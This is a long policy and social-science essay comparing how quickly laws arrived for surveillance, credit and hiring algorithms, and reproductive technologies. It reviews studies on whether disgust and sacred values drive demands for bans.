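The European Union's AI Act has restricted facial recognition since 2 February 2025. Companies may not build face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras. Police may scan faces live in public places only to look for certain victims such as missing people, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must also allow the scan, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it first. The Act allows searches of recorded footage but classes them as high-risk, and the EU has postponed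 the duties for all such high-risk systems.

Courts can also apply older laws to the technology. South Wales Police began scanning crowds in 2017, when Britain had no statute specifically covering the practice. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whom the cameras had probably scanned, sued under general privacy, data protection and equality law. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because its officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

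### Licence-plate cameras in 2026

An automated licence-plate reader photographs passing vehicles, converts each plate into text and records the time and place. The software can alert police at once if the plate is on a list of wanted vehicles. It also stores the other sightings, so an officer can later reconstruct where a driver has been.

American police have used license plate readers since 1998, according to *EFF's State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance* (Schwartz and Alajaji, 2026), but a few cameras owned by separate departments reveal much less than a shared national network. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told a Senate subcommittee that venture capital and AI explain the recent surge in plate readers (*Statement of Chad A. Marlow*, 2026). *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (Congressional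 Research Service, 2026) reports that volunteers had mapped more than 137,000 cameras by August 2026, over 80 per cent of them attributed to Flock Safety, and that no federal law specifically governs how police use them.

One state, New Hampshire, acted early by prohibiting number plate readers in July 2007, with narrow exceptions such as the security of three bridges (New Hampshire General Court's *Senate Bill 41* (2007)). It later replaced the ban with rules for police use, which are due for repeal on 1 January 2027 (New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*).

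At least 28 states now have a statute that mentions plate readers, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State* (2026). Some of these laws do very little, such as Kansas's, which only exempts plate data from public records requests. Six states passed new laws in 2026. Washington's lets police use plate readers only for purposes such as investigating felonies, finding stolen vehicles and searching for missing people, and makes them delete the data after 21 days unless it is evidence (Ban the Cams' *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026)). Connecticut also set a 21-day limit, and since 1 October has prohibited the use of plate data for immigration enforcement.

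A popular measure can still fail, as it has in California. Bills to tighten the state's existing rules on license plate readers have failed every year since 2022. In 2025 the legislature passed one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Johnson (2026) reports in *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* that the 2026 bill cleared the state senate, but the Assembly's majority leader stopped it before a floor vote on the last day of the session. Police said the bill would cripple a tool that helps them solve crimes. Its supporters complained that some departments were already illegally sharing plate data with federal immigration officers, so California had an enforcement problem as well as a gap in its law.

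At the federal level, a court acted before Congress did. A Tulsa deputy had used Flock's network to follow Melissa Kyle's car through more than fifty sightings in a month, from Missouri towards California and back. A search of the car turned up 91 pounds of methamphetamine. Judge Sara Hill excluded the evidence, the first time a federal judge had found that a Flock search violated the Fourth Amendment (R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026)). She distinguished noticing a single plate at one moment from compiling a record of someone's movements. Her decision, first reported on 3 October 2026, is a trial court ruling and does not bind the rest of the country. *Judge rules Flock cameras violate the Fourth Amendment* (Rowe, 2026) notes her view that courts may need to reconsider how older precedents apply as surveillance advances.

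That same week, senators from both parties introduced bills to restrict the cameras. Bernie Sanders, who sponsored the broader bill, complained that "Flock is always watching" (Smalley, 2026, in *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*). Like opponents of the 1960s data centre, he objected to the government's power to track people.

### How records become a score and a decision

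Surveillance collects facts about people, and scoring uses such facts to rank them. To build a credit score, developers take the files of many past borrowers and note who later fell seriously behind, often defined as 90 days late within two years. A statistical model estimates how much each item in a file, such as a missed payment or a nearly exhausted credit limit, raised or lowered the odds of repayment. The developers convert these estimates into points, and each new applicant's score is the total.

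They usually choose a scale on which a fixed number of points doubles the odds. Suppose that at a score of 600, thirty borrowers repay for every one who defaults, and that every 20 points doubles this ratio:

score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 30)

At a score of 640, the odds of repayment are 120 to 1, so about 0.8 per cent of borrowers default. At 580, the odds are 15 to 1, and about 6 per cent default. If the lender earns $100 on a loan that is repaid and loses $2,000 on one that isn't, it breaks even at odds of 20 to 1, or a score of about 588. The lender can then automatically refuse everyone who scores below 588.

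This process can be unfair without anyone intending it. One wrong entry can push an applicant's score below the cutoff, and a seemingly neutral item, such as a part-time job, can partly stand in for sex, but the applicant sees only the refusal.

### Credit scores had rules before most lenders used them

The American firm Fair, Isaac sold its first credit-scoring system in 1958. For three decades, most scoring systems were built for particular lenders. In 1989 the firm introduced a general-purpose score, calculated from credit-bureau files, that any lender could buy.

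Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in October 1974. Lenders at the time often refused married women credit in their own names or demanded a husband's signature. The Act prohibited discrimination by sex or marital status, and in March 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The amendment also allowed lenders to use a statistical scoring system that considered age only if the system was statistically sound and did not count old age against an applicant. Lenders also had to give rejected applicants specific reasons if they asked.

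The United States had a binding rule aimed at credit scoring thirteen years before the general-purpose score existed, and people had demanded it on grounds of equal treatment. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rights-eroding technologies cannot be regulated until the harm is entrenched. However, the Act did not require anyone to test a score before using it, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave people rights over their files but not over the formula.

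European law began by regulating automated decisions rather than lenders. France's 1978 data protection law prohibited decisions that judged a person's behaviour solely by an automated profile. The EU's 1995 directive gave people in every member state a similar protection, which the General Data Protection Regulation has continued since 2018. Under the regulation, a company may not make a significant decision about someone by automated means alone unless a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human reconsider the decision.

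Credit agencies' answer to this was that they only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. A German woman tested that argument after a lender refused her a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. She went to court after the data protection commissioner in Hesse, the state that had passed the first data protection law, took no further action against the company.

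On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise nobody could give the loan applicant the explanation the GDPR requires, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA, the credit agency, had calculated the score, and SCHUFA said it had made no decision. Europeans had held the right against solely automated decisions since the 1995 data protection directive, 28 years before the Court settled that it applied to credit scores.

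### Hiring tools in New York and a law that never took effect in Colorado

Ordinary discrimination law has applied to hiring formulas from the beginning. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that an employer could not use a test that disproportionately excluded Black applicants unless the test was related to the job, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. That reasoning is the same whether a person or a computer marks the test.

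Discrimination by an algorithm can be hard to detect even when existing law prohibits it. In the early 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program to choose which applicants to interview. Its designer had fitted it to human selectors' past decisions, and it marked down women and people with names that looked non-European. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found in 1988 that the school had broken existing discrimination law, but only because two members of staff had complained; rejected applicants could not have known how the program had treated them.

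New York City's council passed a law on automated hiring tools in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that relies on such a tool to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the previous year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. If a tool passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, although it may then face a lawsuit under older discrimination law.

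Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in early 2024 and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may have had no tool that the law covered, but outsiders have no way to tell.

Colorado's more ambitious AI Act, signed in May 2024, would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in jobs, loans, housing and other important decisions. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, while it faced industry criticism and a federal legal challenge, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, so the 2024 act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

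Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision, and it starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)). People who receive an adverse decision will be able to correct wrong information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. The privacy group EPIC objects that many industries are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law. The original law was signed in 2024 but never bound anyone, so it would be misleading to date Colorado's AI regulation from that year.

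### The EU's two speeds

The EU AI Act became law on 1 August 2024. Its prohibitions applied first, from 2 February 2025, and one of them covers social scoring. The Act defines this as rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits, then treating them badly either in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. The ban would cover a city that denied someone a school place because of unpaid parking fines, but generally not a bank that used someone's repayment record to decide on a loan.

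The Act classes hiring and credit systems as high-risk, so companies may sell and use them subject to duties. Providers must manage risks, check data quality, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation took effect six days earlier, on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The National Law Review reports that it moved the date for hiring, education, credit and policing systems to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into other regulated products, the duties start in 2028 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)).

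The same amendment banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent and those that make child sexual abuse material. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says the bans start on 2 December 2026, less than five months after the EU adopted them. Legislators thus banned something widely felt to be degrading while giving employers and lenders sixteen more months to comply.

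This contrast fits the hypothesis better than anything else in the history of surveillance and scoring, because the same legislators made both choices at the same time, but it is still weak support. Social scoring threatens equal treatment and due process, just as hiring and credit systems do, and the EU prohibited it early without any creation taboo. The prohibitions were also easier to obey. A firm can stop offering a forbidden product immediately, but it cannot easily document a credit model to an unfinished technical standard. The missing standards were the European Commission's main argument for delay. Few European companies sold social scoring, whereas thousands of employers and lenders already used the high-risk tools.

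### The lags, and the older law behind them

For most technologies, the table counts from two dates, one for demonstration and one for use. For wiretapping, these are either the telegraph's demonstration in 1844 and its arrival in California in 1861, or the telephone's demonstration in 1876 and the start of Prohibition in 1920, when police tapping became common. The table treats facial recognition as demonstrated in 1991, when two MIT researchers published a near-real-time system, and as used from the 2001 Super Bowl. The dates for plate readers are 1976 in Britain and 1998 in the United States. Those for credit scoring are 1958 and 1989, and those for hiring software are, very roughly, the late 1980s and 2000. Social scoring is dated from a local Chinese trial in 2010. All figures are approximate.

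| Rule | Lag from demonstration | Lag from wide use | Older law that already applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| California wiretap law, 1862 | 18 years | 1 year | Little |
| US Communications Act, 1934 | 58 years | 14 years | State wiretap laws |
| US wiretap law, 1968 | 92 years | 48 years | The 1934 Act, rarely enforced |
| Facial recognition: San Francisco, 2019 | 28 years | 18 years | Search and discrimination law |
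| Facial recognition: EU, 2025 | 34 years | 24 years | Data protection law |
| Plate readers: New Hampshire, 2007 | 31 years | 9 years | A state limit on highway surveillance |
| Plate readers: US federal law | 50 years so far | 28 years so far | The Fourth Amendment |
| Credit scores: US amendment, 1976 | 18 years | −13 years | The 1970 and 1974 credit laws |
| Credit scores: EU AI Act duties, 2027 | 69½ years | 38½ years | Data protection law |
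| Hiring tools: New York City, 2023 | 35 years | 23 years | Discrimination law |
| Social scoring: EU, 2025 | 15 years | Not in wide use | Data protection law |

The last column shows that some of the long lags were delays in enforcing or applying existing law. A federal rule covered wiretapping from 1934, but it was only later that a department was willing to enforce it. European credit applicants had a right from the 1990s, but it was also some time before a court was willing to apply it. American license plate readers are closer to a true gap in the law, since no federal statute was aimed at them and judges have only begun to decide whether the Fourth Amendment covers the network.

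Enforcement may also differ between these technologies and cloning for reasons unrelated to the sacred. Officials who prosecute someone for illegal cloning don't lose a tool they want to use themselves, but the Justice Department had to enforce the 1934 wiretap ban while its own agents were wiretapping.

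## Do disgust and sacred values make people want a technology banned?

When Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning in 1997, he spoke of miracles. Politicians choose words they expect voters to like, so a speech is weak evidence of what voters think, and even weaker evidence of why they think it. Psychologists have studied the question more directly, mostly by asking people about biotechnology and food.

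A creation taboo can speed up a law through public opinion only if people see a technique as a violation of a natural or divine order and condemn it on moral grounds, perhaps out of disgust. They must then refuse to weigh that objection against any benefit and want the law to forbid the technique. Most studies test only one or two of these steps.

### How closely "playing God" goes with condemnation

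In *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (2019), Waytz and Young asked 164 Americans about 19 scientific procedures, such as cloning people and testing a fetus for desirable characteristics. Half rated how far each procedure amounted to playing God, defined as acting like a higher power by intervening in nature or human affairs. The other half rated how morally acceptable each one was. Procedures with higher average ratings for playing God tended to have lower average ratings for moral acceptability. The correlation was −0.50, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation and 0 would be none.

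Using separate groups was sensible, because someone who has just said that cloners are playing God may feel bound to condemn them. But it left only 19 data points, one for each procedure. The standard formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.06 to −0.78, so the true correlation could be anything from negligible to very strong. The procedures that seemed most like playing God may also have seemed the most dangerous.

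In a second study, 365 people rated how much four practices seemed like playing God and how acceptable they were. The correlations were −0.45 for genetically modified organisms, −0.43 for childhood vaccination, −0.25 for military drones and −0.17 for technologies that contribute to climate change. The weaker correlation for drones fits the idea that the taboo mainly concerns making life. Governments encourage vaccination, though its correlation is almost as strong as the one for genetically modified organisms. People who see vaccination as playing God tend to find it less acceptable, but the correlation doesn't measure how many people see it that way.

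The idea of playing God also extends beyond biology. In a pilot study, people thought airline executives who conspired to fix prices were playing God, although the executives weren't tampering with nature. By that standard, a company that secretly scores people might be playing God too, which would make creation taboos harder to distinguish from threats to rights.

Waytz and Young also built a seven-item scale to measure how much the idea of playing God generally bothers a person. People who scored high on it wanted to give less money to the National Science Foundation, which funds American research. The standardised coefficient was −0.30, so a rise of one standard deviation in aversion went with a fall of 0.30 standard deviations in preferred funding. High scorers wanted to give more to the Defense Department and federal prisons, so they weren't simply hostile to government spending.

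The effects were smaller when real money was at stake. The researchers gave 275 people 30 cents each to keep or to divide between two charities, one of which supported stem cell research. More than half kept it all. High scorers gave slightly less to stem cell research, with a coefficient of −0.13, which corresponds to less than 2 per cent of the variation in donations. Another 306 people split 30 cents between two charities fighting vitamin A deficiency, one of them through "golden rice", which is genetically modified to supply the vitamin. The researchers told them that golden rice was the better solution and that Nobel laureates endorsed it. High scorers still favoured the other charity, with a coefficient of the same size, but the result was no longer statistically significant after controlling for politics, religiosity and belief in God.

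Two experiments on novelty are more directly relevant to the timing of laws. In the first, 494 people read about an established scientific procedure with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. They still rated the new one as slightly more like playing God (3.36 against 3.09 on a seven-point scale) and slightly less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26). On average, they found both procedures acceptable.

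The second experiment, with 903 people, repeated this and added a comparison between an old and a new way of sentencing drug offenders. For sentencing, novelty did not affect ratings of playing God, and people found the new practice more acceptable than the old one, whereas in medicine they found the new practice less acceptable. This is close to the contrast in the hypothesis, although many respondents may have disliked existing drug sentences.

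The aversion also seems to weaken with familiarity. In a final study, Waytz and Young asked some people to write about a time when they or someone they knew had played God, and others about cooking a meal. The first group then rated the 19 procedures about 0.2 points more acceptable than the second did. If familiarity has the same effect outside the laboratory, a creation taboo will put the most pressure on legislators while a technique is new. British MPs voted to permit embryo research in 1990, twelve years after the first IVF birth.

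None of these studies measured whether people wanted a procedure to be illegal. People condemn many things, such as adultery, that they don't want to be illegal. The best evidence on support for bans comes from research on genetically modified food.

### Banning food whatever its benefits

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, surveyed Americans chosen to match the population by age, sex and income. They asked whether people opposed the genetic engineering of plants and animals, and whether it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". They called anyone who said yes to both an absolutist. Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 64 per cent were opposed, and 71 per cent of those were absolutists. Nearly half of the 803 therefore said they wanted a ban regardless of the consequences.

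The researchers also described people consuming modified tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and asked respondents how disgusted and angry each scene made them feel. On a scale from 1 to 9, absolutists averaged 5.5 for disgust, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Disgust, but not anger, distinguished absolutists from other opponents.

The survey included the same questions about fishing that kills dolphins, to check whether disgust accompanies any strong moral objection. This time anger, not disgust, distinguished the absolutists. But 72 per cent of people were absolutely opposed to killing dolphins, far more than were absolutely opposed to modified food. Fishing doesn't involve making or redesigning life, so opposition that holds whatever the consequences is evidently not limited to creation taboos and can also arise from ordinary harm.

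Finally, respondents rated five possible legal restrictions on modified food, including a ban on all sales. People who felt more disgust wanted stricter rules (a correlation of 0.36). When the researchers controlled for people's views of the risks, the benefits and the institutions involved, the coefficient for disgust was only 0.12, compared with 0.55 for perceived risk. Perceived benefits made no detectable difference. The link with perceived risk does not fit well with the claim that these people ignore consequences.

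### Disgust, harm or unease?

Gray and Schein (2016) reanalysed the same data in *No Absolutism Here* and concluded that the people classed as absolutists were not absolutists. In this group, perceived risk predicted support for regulation, and disgust had no significant effect once risk and anger were in the model. Gray and Schein calculated that risk explained more than thirty times as much of the variation as disgust did. Risk even predicted this group's views somewhat better than those of other opponents.

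They also doubted that people can answer the question about a ban as the researchers meant it. Someone asked whether child prostitution should be illegal however great its benefits will say yes, but mainly because they cannot imagine any benefits that would outweigh the harm to children. Similarly, someone who believes that modified food causes cancer may be unable to imagine a version that is safe and useful. When they say it should be banned whatever the consequences, they may mean little more than that the consequences are terrible.

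Scott and her co-authors answered that this misunderstands sacred values. A person can think something is harmful and also refuse to accept it in exchange for any benefit.

They also objected to the arithmetic. When two predictors have standardised coefficients β₁ and β₂ and correlate with each other at r, the share of variation they explain together is

R² = β₁² + β₂² + 2β₁β₂r

Gray and Schein compared only the variation that perceived risk and disgust each explain separately. They left out the variation the two explain jointly, which can be large when people who feel disgust also tend to see risk. A method that divides this shared part between them attributed 30 per cent of the variation in support for regulation to risk and 8 per cent to disgust. Risk still explains much more than disgust, but about four times as much instead of thirty.

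The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Gray and Schein accept that disgust is the best predictor of which opponents *describe themselves* as absolutists. Scott and colleagues accept that perceived risk is the best predictor of how much regulation people want. They still disagree about whether disgust makes people believe that modified food is dangerous, or believing it is dangerous makes people find it disgusting. Both sides fitted statistical models to support their preferred order, but a survey taken at one moment cannot show which comes first.

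Another objection is that the feeling may not have been disgust. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, point out that people call many things "disgusting" that they merely dislike. They asked 130 students to imagine seven unpleasant situations, such as stepping in dog mess or standing near someone with body odour. The students took two surveys three weeks apart. In one, they rated how disgusting each situation was, and in the other, they rated specific reactions, including nausea, gagging, loss of appetite and feeling "creeped out". Three weeks after the second survey, they gave their views on several technologies.

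Much as Scott and colleagues had found, students who called the situations disgusting were more likely to want modified food banned whatever its benefits. The correlation was 0.25, the same as for feeling creeped out, but it was only 0.03 for nausea, gagging and loss of appetite. Royzman and colleagues concluded that the emotion behind absolute opposition is unease about an uncertain threat. They also cite a review of more than fifty experiments in which researchers made people feel disgusted before asking for moral judgements. The disgust had a very weak effect, which disappeared after a correction for unpublished results.

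The original team replied that disgust evolved to keep people away from disease in general, and that touching an infected cut is disgusting without making anyone lose their appetite. They also had data from 1,559 people in the United States, Germany and France, who chose pictures of faces to show how they felt about someone eating modified food. For a modified salmon, 31 per cent chose the disgusted face and 20 per cent chose the frightened one. For a modified apple, the gap between the two was only four percentage points.

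Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, suspected that the choice of answers offered was producing the result. When people could choose only between "angry" and "disgusted", 62 per cent chose "disgusted". When they had twelve options, including "neutral", "worried" and "suspicious", fewer than 3 per cent chose "grossed out". A third group wrote down what went through their minds, and fewer than 2 per cent used a word for disgust. Most absolute opponents in that group wrote only about harm and risk. The experiment may understate disgust, because people don't always name their feelings when they explain an opinion, but its results make it hard to treat disgust as the main cause.

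The students who wanted an absolute ban on modified food also tended to want one on stem cell research and on nuclear power, which creates no life. If unease about unfamiliar dangers, rather than disgust, explains all three demands, creation taboos have no special effect, and any strange new technology might provoke early demands for a ban.

However, the same students also answered questions about purity, the part of moral foundations theory that covers sanctity and degradation. Of all the traits measured, concern for purity had the strongest correlation with absolute opposition, at 0.35 for modified food and 0.46 for the three technologies together. Sacred values could therefore matter even if nausea does not.

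### Absolute opponents in Europe, and absolute supporters

European opponents of genetically engineered food are more likely than American ones to want it banned regardless of risks and benefits. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reports surveys of representative samples totalling 1,599 people, in which 93 per cent of opponents in France, 87 per cent in Germany and 81 per cent in the United States held this view. The same researchers' 2019 conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, gives the figures as shares of each whole sample.

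| Country | Not opposed | Opposed, but open to weighing consequences | Opposed whatever the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% |

The 2025 study also found that these opponents treated the issue like a sacred value in other ways. They were more likely to say that a small amount of genetic engineering is as wrong as a large amount, and that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved of it. They were also less willing to eat genetically engineered food and more willing to campaign against it.

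In the experiment described in the 2019 talk, between 9 and 31 per cent of absolutists changed their minds, depending on which argument they read. The researchers concluded that arguments reduce opposition specifically when they address the moral objection. An earlier American pilot study tested ten arguments about risks and benefits and found no reliable effect. The contrast suggests that the objection is partly moral, as Scott and colleagues maintain, but also that many people hold it less firmly than they say.

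Supporters of a technology can sound absolute too. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, surveyed 636 Germans, of whom 76 per cent opposed genetically engineered crops for food. On average, opponents agreed with 2.3 of three absolutist statements. Supporters agreed with 1.4 of the same three statements in reverse, one of which was that engineered crops should be allowed *however great the risks and small the benefits*. Few people can really want to allow a crop that is harmful and has no benefit, so some respondents evidently use such statements to express how strongly they feel, as Gray and Schein suspected.

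Religion doesn't explain the German results. Opponents rated religion as slightly less important to them than supporters did, so they are probably not defending the authority of God.

People can also refuse a trade-off for political reasons. Nawaz and Satterfield (2022), in *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, asked 1,478 Americans and Canadians whether they would accept more gene editing in farming in exchange for less pesticide or less loss of wildlife. Respondents could decline to choose, and 29 per cent did so for pesticides and 24 per cent for wildlife. Those who declined were more likely to be critical of the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops, fertilisers and pesticides from the 1940s to the 1970s.

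Of the respondents who declined the trade-off, 64 per cent said that the question ignored other ways to reach the same goal, and 36 per cent wanted to know who would own and control the technology. The survey offered only these two reasons, so it couldn't have detected disgust or a fear of playing God. Still, a person who rejects a trade-off because it leaves out better options is thinking about consequences. Concern about ownership and control resembles the objections to databanks in the 1960s more than the objections to cloning.

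People also differ by country on how bad it is to alter an embryo. *The genetic technologies questionnaire in the Greek-speaking population* found that Greek speakers, like Germans in an earlier study, thought genetic testing was morally better than editing, and editing plants better than editing animals. But only the Germans judged editing embryos to be worse than editing adults. This difference makes it harder to explain the ban on edited babies as the expression of a universal taboo.

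### Condemning a technology that doesn't exist

Mind uploading, the idea of copying a person's consciousness into a machine, is a cleaner test in one respect. Nobody can do it, so people's reactions cannot come from accidents, companies or existing laws. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants. In the basic story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one by one and copy each cell's function to a computer. When they finish, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer.

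People who valued purity more strongly condemned a scientist for uploading a mind, and so did people who were easily disgusted by sexual matters. These findings held whether the mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and whether or not the body died. Leon Kass, who had defended repugnance as a reason to ban cloning, also appealed to disgust when he condemned uploading.

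So people can object to a technology on grounds of purity long before it works. Such objections would let legislators act early, and in Germany they did act early against gene editing. But people who feared death were more accepting of uploading, and so, surprisingly, were those who condemned suicide. The latter may have seen uploading as a way to preserve life. People can welcome a technique because they hold life sacred, even when others call it an offence against nature.

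People who knew a lot of science fiction were much more likely to approve of mind uploading, and older people condemned it more than younger people did, according to a passage of the paper quoted in the LessWrong post *study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*. As in the experiment about remembering a time when someone played God, people seem to find the idea less shocking as they get used to it.

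### Outrage at algorithms, and what people will take for their privacy

The other half of the hypothesis is that threats to rights provoke less demand for a ban, at least at first. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues tested something close to this in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2023). In eight studies, participants read about companies whose hiring decisions had discriminated by sex. Some were told that a person had made the decisions, and others that an algorithm had. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had made them, although the unfairness was the same, and less inclined to hold the company legally liable.

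The researchers found that people get less angry when a formula rejects women than when a manager does, because they assume the manager is prejudiced but don't think the formula is. Workers in the technology industry responded similarly. This may help explain why the biased selection program at St George's medical school never became as big a scandal as the cloning of Dolly the sheep.

Bigman and colleagues compared discrimination by an algorithm with discrimination by a prejudiced person. They did not test reactions to a violation of the sacred, such as cloning a child, so their result cannot show that discrimination provokes less outrage than such a violation. They also measured reactions to only one employer. An algorithm that thousands of employers use could do far more damage than one bigoted manager, and people might be angrier if they learned of that damage.

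It is less clear whether people treat privacy itself as sacred. *Omission and Compromise*, a study of moral values in Italian politics, includes rights among the things people can hold sacred, and Justice Brandeis's dissent on wiretapping also used the word "sacred".

Most privacy researchers have instead studied what people will accept in exchange for their privacy, which is often very little. For *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave American shoppers gift cards. Some shoppers got an anonymous $10 card, and others got a $12 card whose purchases the researchers could link to the shopper's name. About half of those who started with the anonymous card refused to exchange it for the other, but only about one in ten of those who started with the $12 card would give up $2 to become anonymous.

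Someone who held privacy sacred would choose the same card whichever one they were given first. These shoppers mostly kept the card they had, which suggests a mild preference that depends on the starting point. If that is typical, it matters for regulating data brokers, because people's records are already in circulation and any law would have to restore privacy they have already lost. But a shopping list isn't very sensitive. Many people who would sell theirs for $2 would be appalled by an offer for their medical records or private letters, which the experiment didn't test.

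### A majority that wants a ban may not get one

The link between moral opposition and support for legal restrictions is well established in several countries, at least for food, and the main dispute is over what causes it. But public opposition has not been enough to get genetically modified food banned in the United States. Nearly half of Scott and colleagues' sample wanted it prohibited whatever the benefits, yet by then it had been in general use for about twenty years. Many of these respondents were probably eating it, since modified maize and soya are in a large share of American packaged food.

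One reason may be that people seldom think about the subject until they answer a survey about it. In another American poll from 2013, 54 per cent said they knew very little or nothing about biotechnology. Legislators have little to fear from opinions that voters form on the spot and don't act on.

Strong feelings can still influence politics through the minority who do act. In the German survey, 35 per cent of opponents said they would give five euros to a group campaigning against engineered crops, while 24 per cent of supporters said they would give to a group campaigning for them. The donations were hypothetical, but a similar difference in practice could give opponents more money and volunteers than supporters would get from the same number of sympathisers.

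Law may also shape opinion. The Europeans in these surveys answered after decades of strict rules on modified crops, and many may have taken the rules as a sign that the crops were dangerous or wrong. The higher share of absolutists in France and Germany could therefore be partly a result of regulation. To show that a taboo hastened a law, researchers would need surveys from before legislators acted, and all the food surveys described here came long afterwards.

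## Does the framing predict the timing of laws across cases and countries?

The food surveys came too late to show whether a taboo sped up any law, but the dates of the laws offer a rougher test of the hypothesis.

### Eight technologies in one table

The frame in each row below is the consideration that dominated what legislators, official committees and newspapers said before the rule passed. Each rule is the earliest binding one in the case histories above. For surveillance, the table uses police facial recognition instead of wiretapping because it is closer in time to the other cases.

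A rule counts as early if it came within ten years of the first demonstration or, by the other measure, no more than five years after wide use began. The hypothesis predicts early rules for the sacred cases and late ones for the rights cases. It makes no prediction about recombinant DNA, because that debate was mostly about safety.

| Technology and first binding rule | Dominant frame | Lag from demonstration | Lag from wide use | Did the hypothesis predict it? |
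|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA: Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1977 | Safety | 3 years | −5½ years | No prediction |
| IVF: Victoria, 1984 | Sacred | 6 years | 4 years | Yes, on both clocks |
| Human cloning: Victoria, 1984 | Sacred | −12 years | Not in use | Yes, on both clocks |
| Heritable genome editing: Germany, 1990 | Sacred, with safety | −24 years | Not in use | Yes, on both clocks |
| Databanks: Hesse, 1970 | Rights | 19½ years | 5 years | From demonstration only |
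| Data brokers: Vermont, 2018 | Rights | 50½ years | 49 years | Yes, on both clocks |
| Surveillance: San Francisco, 2019 | Rights | 28 years | 18 years | Yes, on both clocks |
| Algorithmic scoring: US credit law, 1976 | Rights | 18 years | −13 years | From demonstration only |

The hypothesis correctly predicts the timing of laws in all seven cases when the lag is measured from demonstration, and in five of the seven when it is measured from wide use. Random labelling would produce the seven-out-of-seven result about 3 per cent of the time, because there are 35 ways to choose which three cases are "sacred" and only one of them matches the three shortest lags.

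That calculation assumes seven independent cases, but there are fewer. Victoria's infertility act contains the first rule on both IVF and cloning, and Germany's rule on gene editing is a clause in a law about embryos. All three correct predictions about technologies that evoke creation taboos therefore rest on two statutes, which legislators passed in response to IVF.

The clocks also start at different kinds of events. For IVF, cloning and gene editing, the demonstration is the act that people objected to, such as the birth of a baby conceived in a dish. For databanks, it is a 1951 census computer, which hardly anyone objected to. If the clock for databanks started in 1965, when a credit bureau first put its files on a computer, Hesse's law would come five years later and count as early. The hypothesis would then fail on databanks whichever clock one used.

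Other choices about what to count affect the results as much. California outlawed wiretapping a year after the telegraph arrived there, so including wiretapping in the surveillance row would add a failed prediction on the second clock. Sweden's general law of 1973 covered data brokers within six years of the first recorded case. The law wasn't aimed at data brokers, but counting it would change them from the slowest case in the table to one of the quickest.

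People can also dispute which frame fits each technology. The German government defended its clause on gene editing mainly by citing the danger of the experiments. Some critics of databanks used the language of abhorrence, though most critics went on to talk about power.

### The same count in Britain and the United States

The table lists the earliest rule adopted anywhere, which biases the comparison toward any theory that predicts early rules. Tracking the same seven technologies in one country is a stricter test.

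| Where the rules come from | Right, from demonstration | Right, from wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest rule anywhere | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Britain | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| United States, federal law only | 5 of 7 | 3 of 6 |

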